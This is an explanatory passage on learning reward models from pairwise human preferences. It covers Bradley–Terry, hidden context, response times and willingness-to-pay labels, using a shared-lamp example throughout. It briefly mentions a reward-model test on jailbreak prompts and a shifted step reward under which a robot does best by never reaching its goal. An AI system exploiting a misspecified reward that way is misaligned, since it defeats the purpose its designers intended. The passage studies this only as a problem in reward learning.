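People whose ideal is 2 rank the settings 2, 5, 7, while people whose ideal is 5.5 rank them 5, 7, 2. The table shows how often each setting wins, in percent, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores, with setting 2 fixed at zero.

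| Setting | Against 2 | Against 5 | Against 7 | Average | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 55 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| 5 | 45 | – | 100 | 72.5 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 45 | 0 | – | 22.5 | −0.99 |

Setting 2 is the majority winner because 55 percent of people prefer it to each alternative, but the Bradley–Terry model ranks setting 5 highest. At the best fit, each setting's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. When every pair appears equally often, a setting with a higher score also has more predicted wins, so the scores rank the settings by total wins. Setting 5 has the most wins because it beats 7 every time. The fitted model predicts that people pick 5 over 2 in 63 percent of trials, but they do so in only 45 percent.

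*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls this a familiar result for balanced sports schedules. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) explains that it makes the formula attractive in sport, where counting wins is the accepted way to rank teams that have all played each other. But a league has a fixed list of teams, whereas the experimenter chose to include setting 7. Without 7, setting 2 beats setting 5 by 55 to 45 and becomes the Bradley–Terry winner. Setting 2 also wins if the experimenter replaces 7 with 1, or keeps 7 but shows 2 against 5 more than four and a half times as often as each of the other pairs.

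If everyone's utility is a parabola with the same κ, average utility peaks at yet another value, the mean of the ideals, which is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 5.5 = 3.575. A quadratic reward fitted to the pooled choices peaks nearby, at 3.97. Both settings are more than 1.5 steps from anyone's ideal.

Comparing more settings wouldn't make these answers agree. If the experimenter drew pairs evenly from the whole dial, 5.5 would have the highest win total, at 69.75 percent against 68.5 for setting 2. If the dial ended at 7 instead of 10, setting 2 would have the highest total, even though nobody's ideal had changed. The office could reasonably choose 2 to satisfy the most people, or 3.575 to avoid large misses. A high win total is a weaker reason for choosing a setting, because it depends on which other settings are included.

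### When a majority winner exists

Duncan Black proved in 1948 that a majority winner exists when preferences are single-peaked. In *Aggregation and Social Choice*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) summarise his result as showing that the median voter's favourite option beats any alternative. In *Duncan Black*, Vlek describes the setting as a committee that votes on every motion against every other.

The proof starts from the median, which is the ideal of the person in the middle when people are ordered by their ideals. Everyone whose ideal is at or below the median prefers it to any brighter setting, and they make up at least half the group. The same argument works for dimmer settings. It doesn't require equal slopes on the two sides of anyone's peak, or equally strong preferences across people. In the office, the person in the middle has an ideal of 2, so 2 would still be the majority winner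 if the second group's ideal were 9.

Black's result depends on having only one dial. Suppose three people share a lamp with separate controls for brightness and warmth, and their ideals are (4, 3), (7, 4) and (4, 6). They compare three settings in pairs, and each person votes for the setting nearer their ideal. By two votes to one, (3, 3) beats (7, 3), (7, 3) beats (5, 7), and (5, 7) beats (3, 3). Every setting loses to another, so there is no majority winner. Bradley–Terry gives all three the same score, and a developer who saw only those scores might conclude that nobody had a preference.

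Caplin and Nalebuff show that a weaker result can hold with several dials. Under certain conditions on how preferences vary, no alternative can win 64 percent of the vote against the mean voter's favorite option. In the one-dial office, for example, 55 percent would vote to replace 3.575 with 2, which is a majority but less than 64 percent.

### Hidden context

In the office data, the experimenter doesn't know which group each answer came from. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, used "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include a person's identity, the day of the week, the criterion they applied or a random error of judgment. They proved that if pairs are drawn uniformly and the reward can take any value for each option, Bradley–Terry ranks the options by win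 totals, whatever the hidden context is.

They also found that this ranking matches average utility if the hidden context acts like independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every option. In general, though, no method can recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons, even with unlimited data. In the office example, the figure of 3.575 assumes that a miss of a given size bothers both groups equally. If it bothers the people whose ideal is 5.5 three times as much, average utility peaks at 4.49. Everyone makes the same choices in both cases, so a method that uses only those choices must give the same answer.

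Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where the strength of preferences matters. A company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, but a minority badly needs that information. Each comparison counts the same however much is at stake, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave the grant out. Giving extra weight to strong preferences would help here, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

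People can also benefit from answering dishonestly when settings are ranked by win totals. Suppose the people in the office who like 2 claim to prefer 7 to 5. Setting 5's average share of wins drops from 72.5 to 45 percent, setting 7's rises to 50 percent, and setting 2 wins with 55 percent.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied how pooling affects a real reward model, using comparisons of chatbot answers in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained models on the helpfulness choices, the harmlessness choices, or both, and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model trained only on helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52 percent of these prompts, compared with 4 percent for the model trained only on harmlessness choices and 25 percent for the model trained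 on both.

Their proposed remedy is to estimate a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the answers explained 89 percent of the variation in utility in the helpfulness data and 77 percent in the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent in the combined data. A drop like this suggests that a data set mixes criteria. It doesn't show whether people disagree with each other or are inconsistent in their own choices, because the method treats both as hidden context.

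### Disagreement or noise

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous answers to a forced choice can't separate these explanations for any given pair, because the answers show only the overall percentage for each option. In the office, 55 percent of the answers favour 2 over 5, and the table shows three groups of people who would each produce that figure.

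| Who is answering | Chance that two people disagree | Chance that one person changes their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers and picks 2 in 55 percent of trials | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 55 percent always pick 2 and 45 percent always pick 5 | 49.5% | 0% |
| 10 percent always pick 2 and the rest see no difference and guess | 49.5% | 45% |

These groups call for different decisions. If everyone wavers, one shared lamp is enough, and more data will help to set it. If the split is stable, the office needs two lamps. If most people see no difference, the office may as well set the lamp to suit the few who do.

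Asking the same person twice reveals how much of the disagreement is stable. Saravanan and colleagues count a choice of one option as +1 and a choice of the other as −1, and define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance across people of their average answers. They show that

τ/2 = (chance that two people disagree) − (chance that one person changes their answer)

For the stable split, τ is therefore 0.99, and for the wavering group it is zero. Ten people who each answer twice would usually be enough to tell these two apart, since about five would change their answers if they were wavering. Telling the wavering group from the guessers this way would take almost 1,000 people, so it is better to let people say they see no difference. The formula also assumes that people don't remember and repeat their first answer.

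Because answers are noisy, a setting can also win most of the answers when most people prefer another. Suppose 55 percent of the staff slightly prefer 2 to 5 and pick it in 60 percent of trials, while the rest strongly prefer 5 and pick it in 95 percent. Setting 5 then receives 65 percent of the answers. Black's median applies to people's preferences, so an experimenter who wants the majority winner may need several answers from each person.

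### How many answers per person

With enough structure, a few answers from each person can reveal how preferences vary across a population. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, describe each option by a list of features and each voter by a list of weights. A voter's utility for an option is found by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Every voter's weights have the same overall magnitude, which rules out voters who care more than others. The experimenter can construct a pair that differs in any combination of features and sample as many voters as needed.

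Under these assumptions, one comparison per voter is enough to find the option with the highest average utility. To see why, suppose one voter could answer questions about every possible combination of features. The average of the combinations that the voter wanted more of would point in the same direction as the voter's weights. The average over all voters therefore points in the direction of the mean weights, even if each question goes to a different person.

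This doesn't conflict with Siththaranjan and colleagues' impossibility result, because they allow people to differ in how strongly they feel. Ge and colleagues assume that people don't differ in this way, which is hard to check from the choices.

One comparison per voter doesn't reveal how much voters differ. Suppose half the voters want more of some feature and the other half want less of it just as strongly. Every question then splits the voters evenly, whether the feature is length, humour or anything else, so the experimenter can't tell which feature they disagree about. With two comparisons per voter, the experimenter can see which answers tend to come from the same person. Ge and colleagues prove that two are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, although estimating its finer details takes many more voters. The result also holds for voters who answer with noise of a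 known kind.

The lamp is simpler in that one answer per person is enough to trace the whole distribution of ideals, provided people follow the distance rule without error. The percentage who pick the upper setting is then the percentage whose ideals are above the pair's midpoint. The three pairs in the office have midpoints of 3.5, 4.5 and 6, and 45, 45 and 0 percent of people pick the upper setting. So 45 percent of the ideals are between 4.5 and 6, and the rest are below 3.5. The experimenter could have learned this from the same answers that produced the Bradley–Terry recommendation of 5.

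If the midpoints covered the whole dial, the experimenter could also recover the mean ideal, which is the area under the curve of these percentages. The curve is 100 percent up to 2 and 45 percent from 2 to 5.5, so the area is 2 + 0.45 × 3.5 = 3.575.

All of this assumes that people make no errors. One person whose ideal is 2 on 55 percent of evenings and 5.5 on the others would produce the same percentages as the office. Telling the two cases apart would require repeated answers from the same people.

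### One strategy for many prompts

Pooling can cause trouble even when a single labeller makes every choice without error. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat a language model as a set of strategies for answering queries and a router that selects among them. The model learns the strategies in its initial training, and later training changes only the router. They base this on evidence that later training mostly reinforces abilities a model already has, though they acknowledge that researchers still debate the point.

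The router must treat many queries alike because there are far more of them than it can distinguish. For each query, the labeller compares the answers from any two strategies and always picks the more useful one. The developer has all of these comparisons and wants to maximize average utility across queries. The queries take the place of the people in the office, since each has its own ranking of the strategies.

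Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with three queries, three strategies and a router that can't tell the queries apart. The table uses one set of values that fits their example.

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

A strategy scores two points for each query on which it ranks first and one point for each second place. A gets four points, C three and B two. A developer who follows win totals will therefore choose A, and so will one who follows the majority, because A beats each rival on two of the three queries. But C is the most useful strategy overall because it is never bad, even though it is never the best on any query.

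No other way of counting the comparisons can fix this. If C were worth 0.6 on the first two queries and 0.1 on the third, the labeller would give the same answers, but C's total would be 1.3 and A would be the right choice.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a problem of this kind exists for every model and every training method that uses only comparisons. If the model has m strategies, there is always some utility function for which the best possible router's average utility is at least √m times the trained router's, up to a constant factor. This holds even if the comparisons are unlimited and noise-free, and the developer can request new ones during training. It also holds if the strategies' utilities add up to one on every query, so the result doesn't depend on some queries mattering more than others.

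The first part of the proof divides the queries into groups that any router the model can learn must treat almost alike. The second part assigns utilities, using a construction from voting theory, so that different groups need different strategies. This construction is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show how large the loss would be for an ordinary task.

Noise can help in principle, because it depends on how strong a preference is. If the log-odds of each choice equal the difference in utility, a developer with enough repetitions can recover the differences on every query and average them. Zhao and colleagues point out that the developer must know how noise relates to strength. They also show that assuming a Bradley–Terry model alone isn't enough. If utilities serve directly as the worths in the formula, utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same 90 percent preference as 0.09 and 0.01.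 The developer then can't tell from the choices which queries have more at stake, and the best router can outperform the trained one by a factor that grows in proportion to m.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that backtracking, in which a model rechecks and revises its reasoning, resembles strategy C. It lengthens answers to easy questions but leads to correct answers on some hard ones. To test this, they found two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human labeller, chose the direct answer for a substantial majority of the questions. The test shows that a labeller may penalise backtracking when it isn't needed. It doesn't show that comparisons discourage backtracking overall, because it leaves out questions on which only the backtracking answer was correct, where comparisons would favour backtracking.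 Zhao and colleagues note that adding a small number of ratings to the comparisons could greatly reduce the possible loss.

### When the result of a choice is uncertain

Averaging is also necessary when one person's choice can have several results. Suppose a user whose ideal brightness is 6 sets the lamp before each evening. On a quarter of evenings, someone else turns on a ceiling light that adds four steps of brightness. If the user's dissatisfaction grows in proportion to the distance from 6, the best setting is 6. If it grows with the square of the distance, the best setting is 5, because a very bright evening is then much worse than a slightly dim one.

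Like the tent and the parabola, these two users produce the same error-free choices between definite levels. We can tell them apart by having them choose between the two risky settings, since one user prefers 6 and the other prefers 5.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a starker example. A robot can take a safe action with a reward of 0, or a risky one that wins or loses with equal probability. Losing has a reward of −10. If winning has a reward of 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice. If winning has a reward of 9, the risky action is worth −0.5 on average, so the safe action is better. In both cases, a person comparing the results will prefer winning to safety and safety to losing. Both sets of rewards therefore fit every noiseless comparison perfectly, even though the best action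 is different under each.

Knox and colleagues describe another problem, which noise in people's choices doesn't solve. Suppose a robot loses one point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding two points to every step changes the totals of two equally long video clips by the same amount, so people's choices between them can't reveal the change. But the robot now gains a point for every step and does best by never reaching the goal. Adding the same constant is harmless for a lamp because every option receives it once.

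Their solution assumes that people judge decisions instead of results, and so prefer clips in which the robot chose well, even if it was unlucky. A gamble that lost can then be preferred to a safe action if the gamble was worth taking. They prove that such preferences identify the best actions, and their model predicted people's choices in a simulated delivery task better than the usual model did. But it requires people to recognise good decisions, which is difficult if they don't know the odds.

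Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much different kinds of comparison reveal about a reward. In some environments, noiseless comparisons between sequences of actions reveal only the order of the individual rewards and which of them are zero. If the person makes errors that follow the logistic formula with a known amount of noise, unlimited comparisons between sequences of any length determine the reward for every possible step. Noisy choices are therefore more informative than perfect ones, but only if the analyst has the right formula for the noise. Choices between lotteries over complete sequences reveal the relative sizes of differences in total reward even if the person makes no errors.

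The earlier result still holds: choices can identify one user's peak when the lamp does exactly what its dial shows, because this requires only the user's ranking of the settings. How much better one option is than another matters when someone has to weigh a gain for one person, prompt or outcome against a loss for another. Stretching the scale for some people, prompts or outcomes but not others can then change which option has the highest average.

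### Learning each person's taste

If everyone in the office can have their own lamp, nobody has to average their preferences. A developer can also avoid averaging by estimating each user's tastes, as PAL does with its ideal points. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) measures how much users of language models could gain from this and how many choices it would take.

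Fradkin and colleagues used data from Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two randomly assigned models. From 115,396 of these comparisons, they estimated a model in which utility depends on an answer's accuracy, 13 features of its style and several attributes of the system that wrote it. They also estimated how widely the weights on these factors vary between users. They then simulated users with weights drawn from the estimated distribution and offered them answers from ten systems.

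The baseline gave everyone the answer from the system with the highest average utility. Choosing the answer to each prompt that the average user would like best beat this baseline 54 percent of the time. Choosing with full knowledge of each user's tastes beat it 65 percent of the time.

A real developer would have to learn each user's tastes. In a further simulation, 200 users each made 40 choices, and a Bayesian procedure updated its estimate of the user's weights after each choice. It started from the distribution for the whole population, so it needed to learn only how each user differed from the average. After ten choices, it had closed 29 percent of the gap in utility between knowing only the prompt and also knowing the user. After 40 choices, it had closed 58 percent and beat the baseline 60 percent of the time.

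These figures show what 40 choices can achieve if the model is right and people's tastes are stable. The simulated users followed the formula the procedure assumed, and their weights never changed. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates can't separate lasting differences between users from changes in one user's tastes between comparisons, because they treated every comparison as independent. If much of the variation comes from such changes, a user's past choices will predict the next one less well. Repeated choices by the same users over a longer period would separate the two sources of variation.

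The study also can't show anyone's best answer length, because its model makes utility a straight line in the logarithm of length, with a different slope for each user. With everything else held fixed, a straight line puts each user's best length at one end of the range, as it did for the lamp. For a user with average tastes, an answer one standard deviation longer than another wins 60 percent of the time, and an estimated 9 percent of users prefer shorter answers.

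A user who likes answers of about 400 tokens would fit this model badly. They would seem to prefer longer answers if they mostly compared answers of 100 and 200 tokens, and shorter ones if they mostly compared answers of 800 and 1,600. The Arena answers span this range, with a tenth at 81 tokens or fewer and a tenth at 1,700 or more, so the data may well contain evidence of such peaks.

An analyst could look for them by adding the square of log length to the formula and letting its weight vary between users. The peak would probably have to depend on the prompt as well. For one kind of prompt in the study, the longer answer's win rate rose from 60 to 66 percent, so a user may want a long answer to one question and a short one to the next. Estimating a peak for each user and kind of prompt would take more than a few dozen choices per person, unless the analyst could pool choices from users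 with similar tastes to estimate how the best length changes between prompts.

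## Adding information that choices leave out

A forced choice records which option a person picked, but not how much they cared or whether they would have been happy with either. More choices of the same kind often can't provide this information, but an experimenter can record something else during each trial or add a question.

### Why close choices are slow

People usually take longer to choose between two options that they like about equally. The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, explains this by assuming that a person gathers evidence about the options over time. The running total drifts towards the better option at a speed v, the difference in utility, while random fluctuations push it both ways. The person decides when the total reaches a barrier, at h for one option or −h for the other. When v is large, the total usually reaches the better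 option's barrier quickly, but when v is close to zero, it reaches a barrier mainly through random fluctuations, which tends to take longer.

The model gives both the probability P of picking the better option and the average time a decision takes:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2hv))

mean decision time = (2P − 1) × h/v, or h² if v is zero

The first formula is Bradley–Terry with a utility difference of 2hv. A cautious person has a high barrier, which makes them slower but more consistent.

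Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, combine the two formulas. They count a choice of one option as +1 and of the other as −1, then divide the average choice by the average decision time. This gives v/h, which is proportional to the difference in utility.

Suppose the lamp's user has a peak at 6 and a κ of 0.46. They compare 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, and pick the upper setting in 99.9 and 99.6 percent of trials. After 20 trials of each pair, the experimenter will probably have 40 identical answers and can conclude only that the peak is above 3. But if this user takes 2 seconds on average to choose between evenly matched settings, they take 0.54 seconds for the first pair and 0.72 for the second. Dividing the average choices by these times gives 1.84 and 1.38. A straight line through these values, plotted against the pairs' midpoints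 of 2 and 3, reaches zero at 6, the true peak. This is still extrapolation, so it depends on the curve being a parabola and the noise being constant.

Response times are much less useful near the peak. When the midpoint of a pair is at the peak, v is zero, and the timing of the answer adds no information about the peak. For the 80 choices from the user with a peak at 5.5, timing every answer would have added about as much information as ten more choices, even if the experimenter already knew the height of the barrier. Response times therefore help most at the start of a session, when many pairs are easy.

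### Learning from response times

Li and colleagues fitted the diffusion model to data from 112 people in three food-choice studies, then simulated their answers. Given the same total time, a search that used both choices and response times misidentified the best option less often than one that used choices alone. A search that concentrated on close pairs did worse than both, partly because those choices take longer. The simulated people followed the model exactly, so these results show how much response times help when the model is right.

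Real response times also include the time a person spends taking in the options and any time they spend distracted. Li and colleagues found that ignoring the time spent taking in the options made little difference in their simulations. They acknowledge that reliable times require people to stay focused, which is hard to ensure online. Longer written answers also take longer to read, so a choice between answers of 400 and 800 words would look closer than a choice between answers of 50 and 100, even if the reader's preference was equally strong in both.

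*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of response times. It sorts choices from fastest to slowest within a group, such as one annotator's answers or texts of similar length, and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger differences in reward. The method never compares times across groups, so slow readers and long texts distort the results less. If a group contains only one choice, the loss is the same as Bradley–Terry's. In simulations where groups answered at different speeds, the method matched Bradley–Terry with 61 to 83 percent as much data.

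Ranking pairs by response speed didn't work with real times from MultiPref, a set of comparisons of chatbot answers by 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the workers also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it, which lengthened the recorded times. Ranking pairs by agreement among the four people who judged each one worked better, raising the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry. Using the workers' own descriptions of their preferences as "slight" or "clear" raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. But agreement requires several annotators per pair, and it measures how widely people share a preference, even though a widely shared preference may be weak.

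Response times may also help a system adapt to someone new. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) gave a transformer, the type of network behind language models, a few of a person's choices and had it predict another without retraining. For simulated people whose tastes differed from those in the training data, adding response times raised accuracy from 78.3 to 89.1 percent in a simplified transformer and from 69.4 to 87.5 percent in GPT-2. For simulated people who resembled the training data, it lowered the simplified transformer's accuracy from 93.6 to 87.8 percent. In real data from 42 people choosing between gambles over foods, adding times to 16 example choices raised GPT-2's accuracy for unfamiliar people from 63.1 to 70.5 percent. The real data are better evidence than the simulations, although choosing between these gambles took much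 less reading than comparing two essays.

Sun, Xu and Wei also prove that their simplified transformer can't adapt correctly to every new person from choices alone, because it averages the person's choices and then decodes the average with a fixed linear rule. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the same choices doesn't have this limit.

Response times can help even when each person answers only once. In the office with one lamp, choices couldn't show whether a miss bothers the people whose ideal is 5.5 three times as much as it bothers the others. If it does, the diffusion model predicts that they decide about three times as fast. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this link between speed and strength of preference to estimate average utility from anonymous answers. They count each choice as +1 or −1 and multiply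 it by a weight that is large for fast answers and close to zero for very slow ones. They prove that the average of these products converges to the average difference in utility between the two options, however preferences vary.

The proof assumes that everyone has the same barrier. If the people whose ideal is 5.5 are also more cautious, their slower answers will look like weaker preferences. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time.

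They tested the method on 13,793 choices in which 98 people picked between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. They wanted to recover how the average person trades off reward size against delay. Bradley–Terry's estimate was between 6 and 7 degrees from the right direction, however many anonymous choices it used. With 5,000 choices and their times, the new method's estimate was less than 4 degrees off. The improvement is modest because Bradley–Terry was already close.

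### Two yes-or-no judgments for each output

Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's Case V assume the same noise for every option. But readers may judge a plain answer in much the same way each time and vary widely in how they judge a joke. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, therefore give each output a mean utility r and a spread s, as in Thurstone's more general law. The first of two outputs then wins with probability

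Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

Fang and colleagues point out that comparisons alone can't determine the means or the spreads, because the choice probabilities don't change if every mean shifts by the same amount, or if all the means and spreads are multiplied by the same factor. These changes don't affect which output has the highest mean, but sparse data leave more undetermined. If each output appears in only one pair and the outputs share no features, a large difference in means with a large spread fits the data as well as a small difference with a small spread.

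Their solution is to ask two yes-or-no questions about each output on its own, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is good. A "yes" means that the output's utility is above a threshold, τ₁ for the first question and τ₂ for the second. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of answering "yes", the normal curve converts them to z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). The model implies that z₁ = (r − τ₁)/s and z₂ = (r − τ₂)/s. Solving these two equations gives

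s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and readers find answer A acceptable 84 percent of the time and good 50 percent of the time. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, which gives a spread of 1 and a mean of 1. For answer B, the figures are 98 and 50 percent, so z₁ is 2 and z₂ is 0, which gives a spread of 0.5 and again a mean of 1. In a direct comparison, each answer wins half the time, although A is unacceptable eight times as often as B. Against a third answer with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, A wins 76 percent of the time and B wins 81 percent. A Bradley–Terry model would represent B's higher win rate as higher average quality, even though the two means are equal.

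An experimenter who only wants to find the lamp's peak usually doesn't need these questions, because unequal spreads don't change which setting wins a majority. The questions also work only if people apply the same two thresholds to every output. If readers forgive more in a long answer than in a short one, the long answer's estimated mean will be too high.

Existing data sets rarely include such judgments, so Fang and colleagues created them by applying two thresholds to the scores of another reward model, or of a language model acting as judge. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on MultiPref, with judgments from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It was right on 80.4 percent of the pairs in RewardBench, compared with 73.2 percent for the same kind of model without the extra judgments and 71.7 percent for Bradley–Terry. It scored 58.2 percent on another benchmark, PPE-P, slightly below Bradley–Terry's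 59.3. The two comparison models were not trained on DeepSeek's judgments, so some of the gain on RewardBench may come from imitating a stronger model. Collecting the yes-or-no answers from people would test the method better.

Fang and colleagues got better results in best-of-N sampling when they subtracted a multiple of the estimated spread from each output's mean, which favours outputs that are reliably good.

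### Asking what an improvement is worth

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi showed how much a developer can lose by using comparisons to trade one prompt off against another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove the simpler result that no training method that uses only comparisons of responses can always find the model its developer likes best. They also propose a remedy.

Two developers may agree on which response to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. They provide identical comparisons, so any method will give them the same model, even if they prefer different ones.

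Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask labellers for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. They then fit the reward by minimising the sum of

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

where w is the amount. They prove that if the amounts are accurate and cover every pair of responses, maximising this reward leads to the developer's favourite model.

The same question would help the lamp user whose ceiling light sometimes comes on, because the amounts show how fast dissatisfaction grows. Suppose the user would pay $1 to have the light at 6 instead of 8. They would pay $2 to have it at 6 instead of 10 if dissatisfaction grows in proportion to the distance from 6, and $4 if it grows with the square of that distance.

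Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such amounts for pairs of chatbot responses. They reported that giving an amount took about 6 to 10 percent longer than making an ordinary comparison. Whitfill and Slocum held back some of the amounts from training to use as a test. On these, a model trained on amounts had a 56 percent lower squared error than one trained by DPO on the choices alone.

This test favours the new method, because only its model had learned from the kind of label the models had to predict. Whitfill and Slocum reply that the errors would have been similar if the amounts were just noise, or if Bradley–Terry already captured the strength of preferences. The difference in errors is good evidence that the amounts follow a pattern, but labellers could be consistent about something other than importance.

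Another experiment avoids this problem by testing against a different kind of judgment. Labellers gave amounts for three prompts on which two models differed, and separately said which model they preferred overall. In 401 trials, training on the amounts selected the preferred model 90.3 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for DPO. The labellers had judged the models as a whole, so the amounts contained useful information about trade-offs. But with only three prompts, the task was much simpler than training a chatbot.

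Whitfill and Slocum also trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on the full data. On held-out pairs, the model trained on amounts favoured the preferred response 51.6 percent of the time, about the same as DPO's 51.1 percent. Weighting each pair by its amount raised these figures to 56.7 and 52.8 percent. On Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 3.8 to 5.9 percent. DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style, at 66.7 percent compared with 55.6, which fits the idea that training on amounts shifts effort towards more important improvements.

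The labellers never paid the amounts they named. Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that hypothetical and real payments don't differ greatly. If everyone exaggerates by the same factor, the best trade-offs stay the same. Exaggerating only for certain topics, such as medical advice, would be more serious because the model would give those topics too much weight.

People also use money differently, and $5 may mean little to one labeller and a lot to another. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, and report that the combined amounts then form a smooth distribution with a single peak. This scaling is reasonable for their purpose of learning one developer's preferences. In the office, it would also remove real differences in how much a miss bothers people, and those differences are needed to maximise average utility. The labellers agreed with each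 other only about 67 percent of the time on a small shared set.

### Letting people reject both options

None of these changes tells the experimenter whether the winner of a comparison is good enough, except for the yes-or-no questions. A simpler way to learn this is to add a third answer, "neither is acceptable", to an ordinary comparison. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, extend the logistic formula to include it. They set the reward for rejecting both options at zero, so the reward for an option is

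R(option) = log( probability of choosing it / probability of rejecting both )

Suppose a lamp user compares settings 4 and 7 and picks 7 in 50 percent of trials, 4 in 20 percent and "neither" in 30 percent. The reward is 0.51 for setting 7 and −0.41 for setting 4, so 7 is acceptable and 4 is not. Another user picks 7 in 10 percent of trials, 4 in 4 percent and "neither" in 86 percent, so both rewards are below −2. If the two users had to choose one of the settings, the formula predicts that each would pick 7 in 71 percent of trials, and the experimenter couldn't tell them apart. The "neither" answer also helps identify a user who wants more light than the lamp can give, because that user will often reject both 9 and 10.

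The formula assumes that similar options attract separate shares of the choices. It predicts that a user offered one setting with a reward of 0.51 will reject it 38 percent of the time. If the experimenter adds an almost identical setting, the predicted chance of rejecting both falls to 23 percent, although the second setting offers nothing new. Rho and Lee accept this as an approximation and note that closely related options need a more complex model. This problem is a reason to use well-separated pairs for the lamp.

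In AI, the missing zero matters most for best-of-N sampling, which always returns something even when every output is bad. Rho and Lee trained a small language model to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. On 1,000 prompts, the reward model rated 104 unacceptable reviews as acceptable when the system wrote one review per prompt, and 210 when it picked the best of 32. They then had the system write 16 reviews at a time, stopping if the best score passed a threshold and giving no answer if none passed after 32. They set the threshold above zero because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. This cut the number of unacceptable reviews that passed to 63, while the average true reward fell only slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466. The simulated judges followed the formula, so the method still needs to be tested with people.

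Some developers may already have the data for one. Rho and Lee point out that annotators for HelpSteer2, a public set of comparisons, could mark both responses as invalid, but the data set's creators used that label only to remove pairs.

An absolute level isn't always worth measuring. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) presents a method that can collect either ratings or comparisons, and assigns no value to learning the average quality of all the items when that doesn't affect which ones are best. Similarly, if a user is going to keep a lamp anyway, the experimenter only needs to know which setting is best.

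### Which question to add

The table lists the easiest way to get each piece of missing information. The last row is the question about direction from the ankle experiment. Asking it can remove the need to assume equal slopes.

| What choices leave out | Cheapest addition | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| How strong a preference is | Record how long each choice takes | Times mostly reflect deciding, and caution stays the same |
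| How much judgments of each output vary | Ask "Is it acceptable?" and "Is it good?" | People apply the same two standards to every output |
| Whether a gain on one prompt outweighs a loss on another | Ask "How much would you pay for the better one?" | Money means the same across prompts and people |
| Whether the best option is good enough | Add the answer "neither is acceptable" | Similar options attract separate shares of the choices |
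| Which side of a level the peak is on, if the slopes may differ | Ask "Would you like more or less?" | People know their own ideal and which way to move |
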